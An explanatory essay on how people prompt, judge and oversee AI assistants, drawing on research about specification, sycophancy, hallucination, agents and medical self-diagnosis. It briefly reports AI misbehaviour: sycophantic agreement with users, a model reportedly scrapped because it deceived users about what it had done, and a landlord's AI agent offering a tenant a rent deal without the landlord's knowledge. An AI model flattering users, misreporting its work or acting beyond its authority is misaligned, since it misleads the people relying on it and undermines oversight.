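# Human skill in directing AI assistants: prompting, over-reliance and the competences needed for oversight

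## What a person does when working with an AI assistant

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a computer system that answers requests in ordinary language. The user writes a prompt, meaning the request together with its context and conditions, and the assistant returns an explanation, a letter, a table or computer code. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of American adults used such systems in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% of adults use one every day, most commonly to search for information or to do tasks at work.

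Two people who bring the same problem to the same assistant can get very different results, partly because of what they do. Users have to say what they want, judge what comes back, and step in when something goes wrong. For example, a tenant whose landlord has kept part of her deposit after she moved out might ask an assistant to help her write a letter. She can go wrong at each of these tasks, in large part because of how the assistant produces its text.

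### From prompt to answer

The assistant contains a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. The only facts about the tenant's case that enter the calculation are those in the text: her prompt, the conversation so far, and any files, saved notes or search results that the product adds.

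*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) lists three standard stages in making such a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, which gives it its fluency and most of its general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on curated pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have continued with more questions. In preference alignment, people compare responses, and further training shifts the model towards the sort they preferred.

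Now suppose the tenant types only "Write a letter to my landlord asking for my deposit back." She has left out the country, the date she moved out, the sum, and the fact that the landlord sent her an itemised list of deductions, one of which she accepts. Any letter will involve assumptions about these details, and the model produces one that is probable given the text it has. It will most likely demand the whole sum, in the usual tone of such letters, and apply the rules of whichever country the wording suggests.

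*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes this kind of request from an ambiguous one. "Make the letter stronger" is ambiguous because it could mean angrier wording or better evidence, and a careful reader can see both meanings. The tenant's prompt is underspecified because her aim is clear but facts about her case are missing. Those gaps are harder to notice, since users seldom know what information the model lacks, and the model can fill them with assumptions and still return a confident answer.

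A model's assumptions about what a prompt leaves out are often fine, which is why short prompts work as well as they do. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, leaving some of them out of the prompt and checking whether the output met them anyway. Models often met the unstated requirements, but inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to degrade when the model was updated.

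A human helper would probably have asked the tenant a question or two. People often leave things unsaid and rely on the listener to ask. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study of conversation logs in which humans were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. Developers have since worked on this. Anthropic, which makes Claude, trains its models to ask about ambiguous tasks, and the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its programming product asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company says it cannot tell whether the product asked at the right moments.

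### Why an answer can be fluent and wrong

The tenant's letter might cite a numbered section of a housing act that would support her claim perfectly but does not exist. The usual word for this is hallucination, meaning a plausible but false statement presented as fact.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student facing a hard exam question. They argue that pre-training produces some errors because, where nothing in the data distinguishes a true statement from a false one of the same form, the model will sometimes produce the false one. Section numbers are a likely example, since one number looks much like another. The errors then survive later training because of the way developers grade their models. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance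 of being right expects 0.2 points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so guessing is always the better policy. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would be better whenever the chance of being right fell below one half. Kalai and colleagues want the main existing tests rescored along these lines.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and preference training passes that bias on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a theorem that, under a formal definition of hallucination, every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The theorem gives no rate for ordinary questions about deposits, and the same review points to evidence that models have usable internal signals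 of their own uncertainty. Developers can greatly reduce the error rate, but users can't judge it from the prose, because the same process produces the invented section and the real one, and both sound equally assured.

### Why assistants tend to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and affirm users and to mirror their beliefs, even when those beliefs are incorrect. If the tenant writes "He can't charge me for cleaning, can he?", the model may simply agree with her and supply reasons. The question "When can a landlord charge for cleaning?" gives the model less of her opinion to agree with.

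*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. A landlord and a tenant in a dispute could each consult the same assistant and be told that they were right. The paper also cites work in which users reliably triggered this behaviour by stating their opinion, while claiming to be an expert made almost no difference.

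Researchers disagree about the cause of sycophancy. The common explanation is that people like agreement and so reward it during preference alignment. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of these human judgements and found support for only a weaker version of this explanation. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* goes further, attributing sycophancy mainly to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning and only secondarily to preferences. Whatever the cause, an assistant's agreement with a view the tenant has just expressed is poor evidence for that view.

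### Saying, judging and stepping in

**Saying what is wanted** covers the aim, the facts of the case and the conditions the result must meet. The tenant's mistake here was to leave out the landlord's list of deductions. Even if every sentence of the resulting letter is true, it is the wrong letter because it demands money she does not think she is owed and does not answer the landlord's points.

*Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a London tenant named David who looked up the rents of similar flats himself before he had an AI model draft the paperwork to challenge a rent increase. The tribunal sided with him and cut his rent by about $279 a month. This is one case, and the rent comparison David did himself may well have counted for more than the drafting.

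**Judging what comes back** means deciding whether the output is correct and whether it suits the purpose. Suppose the tenant has supplied all the facts, and the new letter is good except that it cites a housing act section that does not exist. She is a little suspicious and asks the assistant whether it is sure. It replies that it is, and she posts the letter. Her mistake was to treat the assistant's assurance as a check. She needed to check the letter against a separate source, such as the text of the act, her tenancy agreement or an advice service for tenants. A second assistant is a weak substitute. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reports that when the estate agency 1st Avenue compared three major AI platforms on rental questions, each gave different guidance on costs, tenancy rules and safety checks. Such disagreement can alert a user to a problem,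 but it does not show which answer is right.

Relying on an AI assistant's advice can put much more than a deposit at risk. Tech Times UK's *60-Year-Old Man Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Cost Him His Home* (2026) covers a lawsuit by Klaus Elmfelt, a Danish man who alleges that he withheld rent on ChatGPT's advice and that its assurances contributed to his eviction and homelessness. If his claims are accurate, he acted on a legal opinion that he had no independent reason to believe.

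**Stepping in** means correcting the assistant, starting again, taking the work over or stopping it. Suppose the tenant notices in the third draft that the letter names a complaints body in another country. She asks the assistant to change the name, and it does, but the deadline and the complaints procedure, which rest on the same wrong assumption about where she lives, stay in the letter. This happens because an assumption from an early turn affects every later turn and may become apparent only in the final answer, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* describes. She would have done better to state the country and start again.

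Users can also give up too soon. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at programming sessions that had run into trouble. When the user appeared to be a novice at the task, 19% of these sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. A model made those ratings from transcripts, so the exact figures may be imprecise, but the gap is wide.

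### When the assistant is an agent

An agent is an AI assistant that carries out many steps by itself. It runs on the same kind of language model, with tools attached. The model writes some of its text as commands, for example to open a web page or send an email. Software executes each command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Such products have recently reached ordinary consumers. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. They became available to $20-a-month subscribers in December 2026, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Agent use is still much rarer than chatbot use. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults use agents, based on a survey of 7,675 people published before the December release.

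The best measurements of how people work with agents come from programming. Anthropic's study of expertise covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session contained about four prompts. Each prompt led to around ten actions and an average of 2,400 words of output, so the user was responsible for roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. In Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy, the median stretch of unattended work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Models have become much more capable since then, and those long stretches have probably lengthened too.

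When a person gives fewer prompts, each one has to specify more. If the tenant gives an agent access to her email, she must decide beforehand whether it may send the letter or only draft it, and whether it may accept a partial refund. If she leaves something out, the agent may send a bad email instead of just drafting one. Sometimes the agent starts a task without being asked, and the user only has to decide whether to approve it. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price drop on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

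A person has to judge an agent's work differently because it arrives finished. The tenant may get a message that the dispute is settled when the agent has agreed to deductions she would have contested. She has to read the correspondence to find this out, because the message is also a model's output and can be wrong. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before release, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

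A person working with an AI assistant has to decide when to step in. In the autonomy study, newer users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching and intervening when it mattered. They may also have been attempting harder tasks, where more goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so many interruptions belatedly fix an incomplete request.

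Sometimes nobody intervenes in what an AI assistant does. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Laura Mack, a tenant in North Carolina, received an email giving her more time to pay $4,000 in overdue rent. Days later she received an eviction notice. The landlord's AI agent had written the email, and the landlord says it did so without the landlord's knowledge. Anyone in the office who had read the correspondence before starting the eviction could have noticed the contradiction. Mack lost her home, though she had not chosen to use an AI system.

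All these cases raise three questions. The first is how much skill in asking changes what a person gets from an assistant. The second is when reliance (acting on an AI system's output) becomes over-reliance (accepting output that is wrong or handing over a task that one should have kept). The third is which competences a person needs for human oversight, the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use.

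## How much the wording of a request changes the result

Advice on prompting mixes three different things. Set phrases and tricks are wordings that a user can add to almost any request, such as "think step by step", "you are an experienced lawyer" or a promise of payment. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024), which tested offers of tips from $1 to $1,000, traces the promise of payment to a social media post. Full specification means stating everything about the particular task that the result depends on, such as the tenant's country and the deduction she accepts. Prompt adaptation means changing how one writes prompts after seeing how a model behaves, for example by giving more detail after noticing that a new model uses it.

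A person can be good at one of these skills and bad at the others, and better models affect them differently. These skills concern only what the user writes, whereas collaborative ability also depends on what the user does with the answer. Collaborative ability is how well a person performs with an assistant, estimated separately from how well they perform alone.

### Set phrases and tricks

Researchers have tested politeness repeatedly, with contradictory results. In *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored about 60 on language tests with the politest of eight wordings and about 52 with the rudest. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) reports that rude prompts did better than polite ones on multiple-choice questions.

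In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) put 198 PhD-level science questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, asking each question 100 times under each wording. On one question, switching between "Please answer" and "I order you to answer" changed GPT-4o's share of right answers by 61 percentage points. On another, it changed the share by 63 points in the opposite direction. Over the whole set, these differences cancelled out for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed a small difference on only one of three pass marks. A user who tries a new wording on one question may therefore see a large, real improvement that doesn't predict its effect on the next question, which I suspect is how much prompting folklore began.

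Removing an instruction about the format of the answer did more harm. The share of questions answered correctly on all 100 attempts fell by about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 12 for GPT-4o mini. But the share answered correctly on most attempts hardly changed, so the instruction mainly made the answers more consistent. Telling the models that they were "a very intelligent assistant" made no noticeable difference on average.

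"Think step by step" is much better supported by research. A model builds on its own text, so it can use the intermediate results it has written to work out later ones. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that prompting for written steps helped most on hard problems with several steps and little on problems with one or two steps, where a large model was already right at least 90% of the time.

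Models now write out their reasoning steps even without the phrase "Let's think step by step". Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared the phrase with two kinds of direct answer. They got requested answers by telling the model to give only the final answer. They got forced answers by writing the opening of the reply themselves and cutting the model off a few words later, which left no room for reasoning. The most accurate of their 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, the phrase raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers but by only 2.7 points over requested ones, because Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the questions even when told not to show any working.

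Written reasoning therefore still improves results a lot, but asking for it adds little. (Forcing an answer can disturb a model in other ways too, so the 16 points may not be due to reasoning alone.) The flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can't switch this off. Even the 29 smaller models in the study gave long answers to practically every school mathematics question when the prompt gave no instruction about showing working.

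Some prompting techniques reduce accuracy because they suppress this reasoning. Showing the model a few examples, which prompting guides often recommend, can have this effect. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved questions before the real one, with answers but no working, the models imitated the short answers. The share of long answers fell from 44% to 4%, and average accuracy on school mathematics fell by almost 6 points.

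Elaborate recipes have a mixed record as well. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested two versions of a medical prompting recipe on 36 clinical cases. The recipe helped three models choose diagnostic tests, their weakest task, but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on the other four tasks. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) found that such techniques added little for larger models once experts had helped write a careful prompt. Set phrases lose value as models improve, partly because developers build the useful ones in.

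### Full specification

Specification should last longer, because it supplies information that the model may have no other way of getting.

*What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of 30 people with little prompting experience. Each participant wrote prompts to reproduce existing programs, such as a game of Tic-Tac-Toe and a chatbot that gives travel advice. They could see how the programs behaved, so the hard part was noticing the requirements and stating them. One group then watched a standard prompting tutorial and practised with ChatGPT. The other group practised only stating requirements, while a tutoring program pointed out what they had missed or got wrong.

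Each score was the average of the share of requirements the prompt stated correctly and the share of desired features in the output. The group that practised requirements rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the tutorial group gained about 1 percentage point. Most of the improvement came from omitting fewer requirements. Omissions fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person, but wrong or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Half of the score measures what the first group had practised, and the second test came straight after the training, so the lasting benefit may be smaller. But prompts that stated more requirements correctly also tended to produce better programs.

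Ma and colleagues also tested whether better tools or models would make the skill unnecessary. They ran the participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites prompts. The tool improved the prompts but did not close the gap between trained and untrained writers. When they then replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, a newer reasoning model, the output followed the stated requirements more closely, which made stating them more worthwhile in this test.

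Models have improved a lot since then. An assistant that asks good questions or reads the user's files can now find some of the missing facts itself, though it still can't find a fact that nobody has written down.

### Prompt adaptation

Some of the benefit of a better model comes from the model itself and some from people learning to use it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues separated the two in two experiments with 3,750 participants and nearly 37,000 prompts (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2025).

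Each participant was randomly assigned one of three OpenAI image generators: DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3. In the default version of DALL-E 3, the language model GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt before the image is generated. The other version had a hidden instruction not to change the participant's wording. Participants did not know which generator they had. They had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts, and received $4 plus an $8 bonus if their best image came in the top fifth. The generators kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to be complete in itself.

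In December 2023, 1,893 participants used DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3 to copy a target image as closely as possible, and software scored how similar their results were to the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than people with DALL-E 2, a modest difference. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the extra words added description rather than padding.

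The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The change of model alone produced 51% of the total gain. The prompts that people had written while using DALL-E 3 did better still, and that difference accounted for another 48%. On DALL-E 2, however, these newer prompts had no clear advantage. Much of the adaptation seems to have been adding detail, which helped only once the model could act on it.

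The other experiment, in mid-2025, asked 1,857 participants to design a logo from a short brief, such as one for a Vermont brewery that had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. A language model judged the logos in pairs. DALL-E 3 improved the results by 0.57 standard deviations, with about 93% of the gain coming from the model and about 7% from adaptation. The contribution from adaptation was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although people again wrote prompts about 25% longer. This is probably because many different logos can satisfy a brief, whereas a missing detail spoils a copy. The tenant's letter is closer to the copying task because it has to match the facts of her case.

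The estimate of "about half" is imprecise, since its reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 90% of the gain. The logo estimate is more precise, with an upper limit of about 16%, but it depends on an AI's aesthetic judgments. Jahani and colleagues tried to check those judgments by having people compare some 19,000 pairs of images, but people often disagreed so much that their ratings could neither confirm nor refute the AI's.

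Automatic rewriting of prompts by GPT-4 did not replace adaptation. In the copying task, it reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%, apparently because GPT-4 often added details that did not belong in the target. In the logo task, it raised scores by 3.2%, but the interval ran from −5.6% to 12.1%, so it may not have helped. The comparison is also less clear because GPT-4 altered 59% of the prompts it was told to leave alone, though less heavily than those it was meant to rewrite.

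The image models are now old, with DALL-E 2 dating from 2022 and DALL-E 3 from 2023. The percentages describe one upgrade, in a setting without the back-and-forth of an ordinary chat. The contrast between tasks with a fixed target and open-ended tasks is more likely than the percentages to apply to other models and settings.

### Do better models call for more effort?

Jahani and colleagues also give a simple formula for how the quality of a result depends on the model and the user:

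Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Let θ be the model's capacity and s the user's skill, both between 0 and 1, and let x be the user's prompting effort. Quality Q rises with all three but stays below 1, and each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Each unit of effort reduces the user's net benefit by k, so the user chooses x to maximise Q − kx. If θs > k, the best effort is x* = ln(θs/k)/(θs), which gives quality Q* = 1 − k/(θs).

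When a better model raises θ, the model effect is the change in quality if the user's effort stays the same, and the prompting effect is the further change when the user moves to the new best effort. Replaying the prompts was a way to measure these two effects. The table shows both for a user with skill s = 0.5 when θ rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

| | Costly effort (k = 0.15) | Cheap effort (k = 0.05) |
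|---|---|---|
| Best effort with the old model | 1.44 | 6.93 |
| Best effort with the new model | 2.45 | 5.20 |
| Quality with the old model | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Quality with the new model and the old effort | 0.4375 | 0.9375 |
| Quality with the new model and its best effort | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Model effect | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Prompting effect | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |

When effort is burdensome, the better model makes more effort worthwhile, and half of the gain comes from the user. A user who finds effort easy was already working hard and getting good results. With the better model, this user can save 1.73 units of effort, and that saving is worth about 0.087, more than the 0.0625 lost in quality. It therefore makes sense for the user to work less, and the prompting effect is negative.

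The December 2025 preprint of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* says in its main text that best effort "also rises" with the capacity of the model. The formula in its appendix contradicts this, because the prompting effect there is proportional to 1 − ln(θs/k), which turns negative once θs is more than about 2.72 times k. The published version correctly says only that best effort "may change".

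Both versions assume that k is close to zero, which puts nearly all users in the range where best effort falls. That fits badly with the copying experiment, where people wrote longer prompts and benefited, unless effort was more burdensome for them than the researchers assume. For tasks without a ceiling on quality, the appendix uses another formula, Q = ln(1 + (θ + s)x). Best effort then always rises with θ, but when k is small, the prompting effect is only a small share of the gain, much as in the logo experiment. The researchers offer both formulas as illustrations. They help define the two effects, but users can't use them to predict whether more work will improve their results with the next model.

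### Can people learn it from a course?

The participants in the image experiments adapted by trial and error, without lessons. It is less clear whether a course in prompting improves people's work.

Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, gave 29 science journalists in Switzerland a two-hour workshop in April 2024. It covered giving examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and refining a prompt over several attempts. Before and after the workshop, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the abstract of a medical study into a social media post. One study concerned psychiatric hospitalisation and the other gun violence. Half of the journalists wrote about hospitalisation first, and the rest started with gun violence.

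The number of journalists who refined their prompts over several attempts rose from 16 to 21. The journalists' average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 on a seven-point scale. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, but that change could easily be due to chance.

The posts themselves did not clearly improve. Four experts scored them, adding points for depth and subtracting points for errors. The average score for posts on hospitalisation rose from −1.31 before the workshop to −0.69 after it, but the score for posts on gun violence fell from 0.13 to −0.62. The paper describes both changes as non-significant in its text, but its table lists p-values below 0.05 for both. A panel of 285 ordinary readers saw no consistent improvement either.

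Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the workshop may have suited one topic better than the other. A simpler explanation is that one half of the journalists wrote better posts, which would produce these scores even if the workshop had no effect. The two halves swapped articles after the workshop, so the same half wrote the higher-scoring posts on both topics, covering gun violence before the workshop and hospitalisation after it. Averaging the changes on the two articles gives an effect of about −0.07 points, which is close to zero.

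The study was too small to show that training fails. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 222 participants to reliably detect an effect of the size they observed. The study also had no untrained group, so the journalists' higher opinion of their own expertise could come from practice or just from having attended a course.

*Prompt Coach* (2026) reports that 13 of 15 professional software developers wrote better prompts after using an AI tutor. But the language model that scored the prompts used the same set-up as the part of the tutor that evaluates prompts, so the developers may have partly learned to write prompts that this evaluator scores highly. The study did not measure whether their code improved. It also found almost no correlation (0.11) between years of programming experience and prompt quality, but with only 15 people, the true correlation could be anywhere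 from moderately negative to fairly strongly positive.

*Using Generative AI Well* (Brenøe and Thieme, 2026) describes a much larger trial under way in Switzerland, with a planned sample of about 2,200 students in 74 schools. All the students receive standard training in applying for apprenticeships, and half of the schools add a 90-minute workshop on generative AI. Volunteers will rate the students' application documents and mock interviews, and the researchers will track which students find a place in further education or vocational training. The trial is large enough to detect an improvement of about 0.16 standard deviations in the ratings. It has not yet reported results and is due to run until the end of 2028, when the students will probably be using very different models.

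## What people leave out, and why some get better answers

A course can teach people to state the facts that matter, but they first have to recognise which facts matter. A patient with a bad headache may not know that a doctor would want to hear how quickly the pain came on, so doctors ask. Asking an assistant well is therefore partly a conversational skill, which includes working out what the other side doesn't know and noticing when a reply rests on a misunderstanding.

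### How a correct diagnosis gets lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to act out medical scenarios. In one, the participant is a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

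The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a health website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, they did so in 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the model. The participants' final answers included one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a share of up to about 48%.

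Averaged over the three models, about 26 percentage points of accuracy were lost before the model named a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Incomplete descriptions reduced accuracy a lot, but participants' failure to use what the model had told them reduced it more.

The scoring accounts for some of that later loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions were not penalised, so longer lists had an advantage. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, while participants named only 1.33. But participants also chose poorly, doing only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those in the participants' answers.

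The results for choosing a course of action were less bad. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group. This measure probably matters more to a patient, since someone who goes to hospital with the wrong condition in mind still sees a doctor. By this measure, the assistants did no detectable harm but were no better than a search engine.

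### What the conversations left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Any of these details might have pointed to the right answer.

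Two other participants had a scenario that described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that typically causes a sudden headache. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care to that participant and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

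The researchers present this pair as evidence that models respond inconsistently to similar messages. It also shows that one missing detail can change the advice, in this case how the headache began, which a doctor would have asked about. GPT-4o should still have recommended urgent care, because the symptoms it was given, a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, can mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario.

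Several participants relied on closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A question like this steers the reply towards one explanation, so the reply may leave out others. It also reveals what the user suspects, which makes a sycophantic answer more likely. An open question such as "What could cause this, and what else would you need to know?" avoids both problems.

Some participants handled the conversation well. One seems to have deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the model suggested. Another, given a kidney stone scenario, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it back to a correct conclusion. By contrast, one participant justified a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

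The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. One model gave a participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

Developers often test medical assistants on simulated patients, which are cheaper than real people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, using everyday language, its final answers included a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than the human participants' answers did. The scenarios that were hard for simulated patients also didn't tend to be the ones that were hard for people. A language model playing a patient has the whole scenario in its input whenever it writes a message, and telling it to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. Simulations therefore probably miss many of the omissions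 that matter most.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and its models are now very old. Those models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so a lack of medical knowledge was hardly the obstacle. Newer models know more medicine, but it is unclear whether they are better at getting information from patients and explaining their conclusions.

Comparable trials with people are scarce. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a randomised trial comparing a chatbot with ordinary internet search for self-diagnosis. The registry lists the trial as completed, and its results should help check Bean and colleagues' findings. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) covers a study in which the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation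 on preset safety grounds, but the study had no comparison group.

### Measuring collaborative ability

Some participants in Bean and colleagues' study got much more out of the same model than others. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to measure and explain such differences in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*.

The researchers used an existing dataset of 667 people answering 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine more with an AI assistant, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, chosen at random. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

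Raw scores would be misleading here because some people got harder questions than others. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, which estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of getting it right. If their ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The method can separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they were given because about 20 people answered each question, roughly 5 alone and 15 with an assistant.

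Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an assistant (collaborative ability). They also gave each question two difficulties, one with the assistant and one without, because an assistant makes some questions much easier and others only slightly easier.

Three questions give little information about how good any one person is alone, since a few lucky guesses could produce a perfect score. The method therefore pulls individual estimates towards the average and focuses on patterns across the whole group. This makes it possible to estimate how closely the two abilities go together, but not to reliably identify the best collaborators.

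The correlation between people's ability when working alone and their ability when working with an assistant was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. It would be 1 if the two abilities were the same. People who did well alone tended to do well with an assistant, but there were many exceptions.

The true correlation between solo and collaborative ability may be considerably higher. It was 0.64 among participants who answered six questions alone, which gives a better measure of their solo ability. Squaring the correlations shows that solo ability accounts for about 12% of the variation in collaborative ability on the main estimate and about 41% on the higher one, which still leaves more than half unexplained.

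### How much people gained

People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and Llama alone got 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points on average, and that working with Llama raised them by 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average person. The two models scored 32 points apart on their own, but the people using them scored only about six points apart.

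The weakest participants gained the most, and the researchers report that AI narrowed the gap between users by 59%. That figure is the fall in variance, from 1.39 to 0.58. Variance exaggerates the change because it is a squared quantity, and the standard deviation fell by only about 35%. Some of the narrowing is also an artefact of the test, since strong participants already got most questions right and had little room to improve.

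Copying the assistant's answers does not explain how a weak model helped people so much. Some participants had to give a provisional answer before using the assistant, which allows a more direct test. In 1,395 cases, either the person was right and the AI model typically wrong, or the reverse.

Someone who sticks with their own answer 70% of the time, regardless of who is right, will keep 70% of their correct answers and switch to 30% of the model's correct answers. Those two rates add up to 100%, as they would for any other fixed habit. The participants' two rates added up to 147%, so they had some ability to tell which answer was right.

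Participants also improved on questions the AI model "could not solve" by itself, meaning those it got right less than half the time in separate tests. The researchers take this improvement as evidence that conversation produces answers neither side would have reached alone. However, the assistant may have given the right answer in some of these conversations, which weakens this evidence.

Using an assistant sometimes made people's answers worse. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. With GPT-4o, about two thirds of these harmful switches happened on questions the model could answer correctly. Better models would prevent few of those switches, because they resulted from what the person asked or how they used the reply.

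### Knowing what the assistant knows

Theory of mind is the ability to understand what another party knows, believes and intends. Earlier research found that it predicts how well people work in human teams. To use it with an AI assistant, a person needs an accurate picture of what information the assistant has and where it is likely to go wrong, but doesn't need to believe that the assistant has a mind. The participant who trusted an AI because it "seemed pretty confident" also attributed a mental state to it, but a misleading one.

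Riedl and Weidmann had another language model, GPT-4.1, rate participants' prompts from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. Prompts scored higher if the user explained what they already knew, supplied context that the assistant lacked or challenged an answer with something like "could you be wrong?" They scored lower if the user wrote "answer this question" without including the question. The rating instructions also listed "stomach hurts sharp pain" as a low-scoring prompt, because the user is treating the assistant like a search engine. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out similar details.

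People whose prompts showed more signs of theory of mind did better with an assistant but had no clear advantage when working alone. The same person also tended to get better replies on questions where their prompts showed more of these signs than usual. Experience with AI doesn't easily explain this, because it hardly changes from one question to the next.

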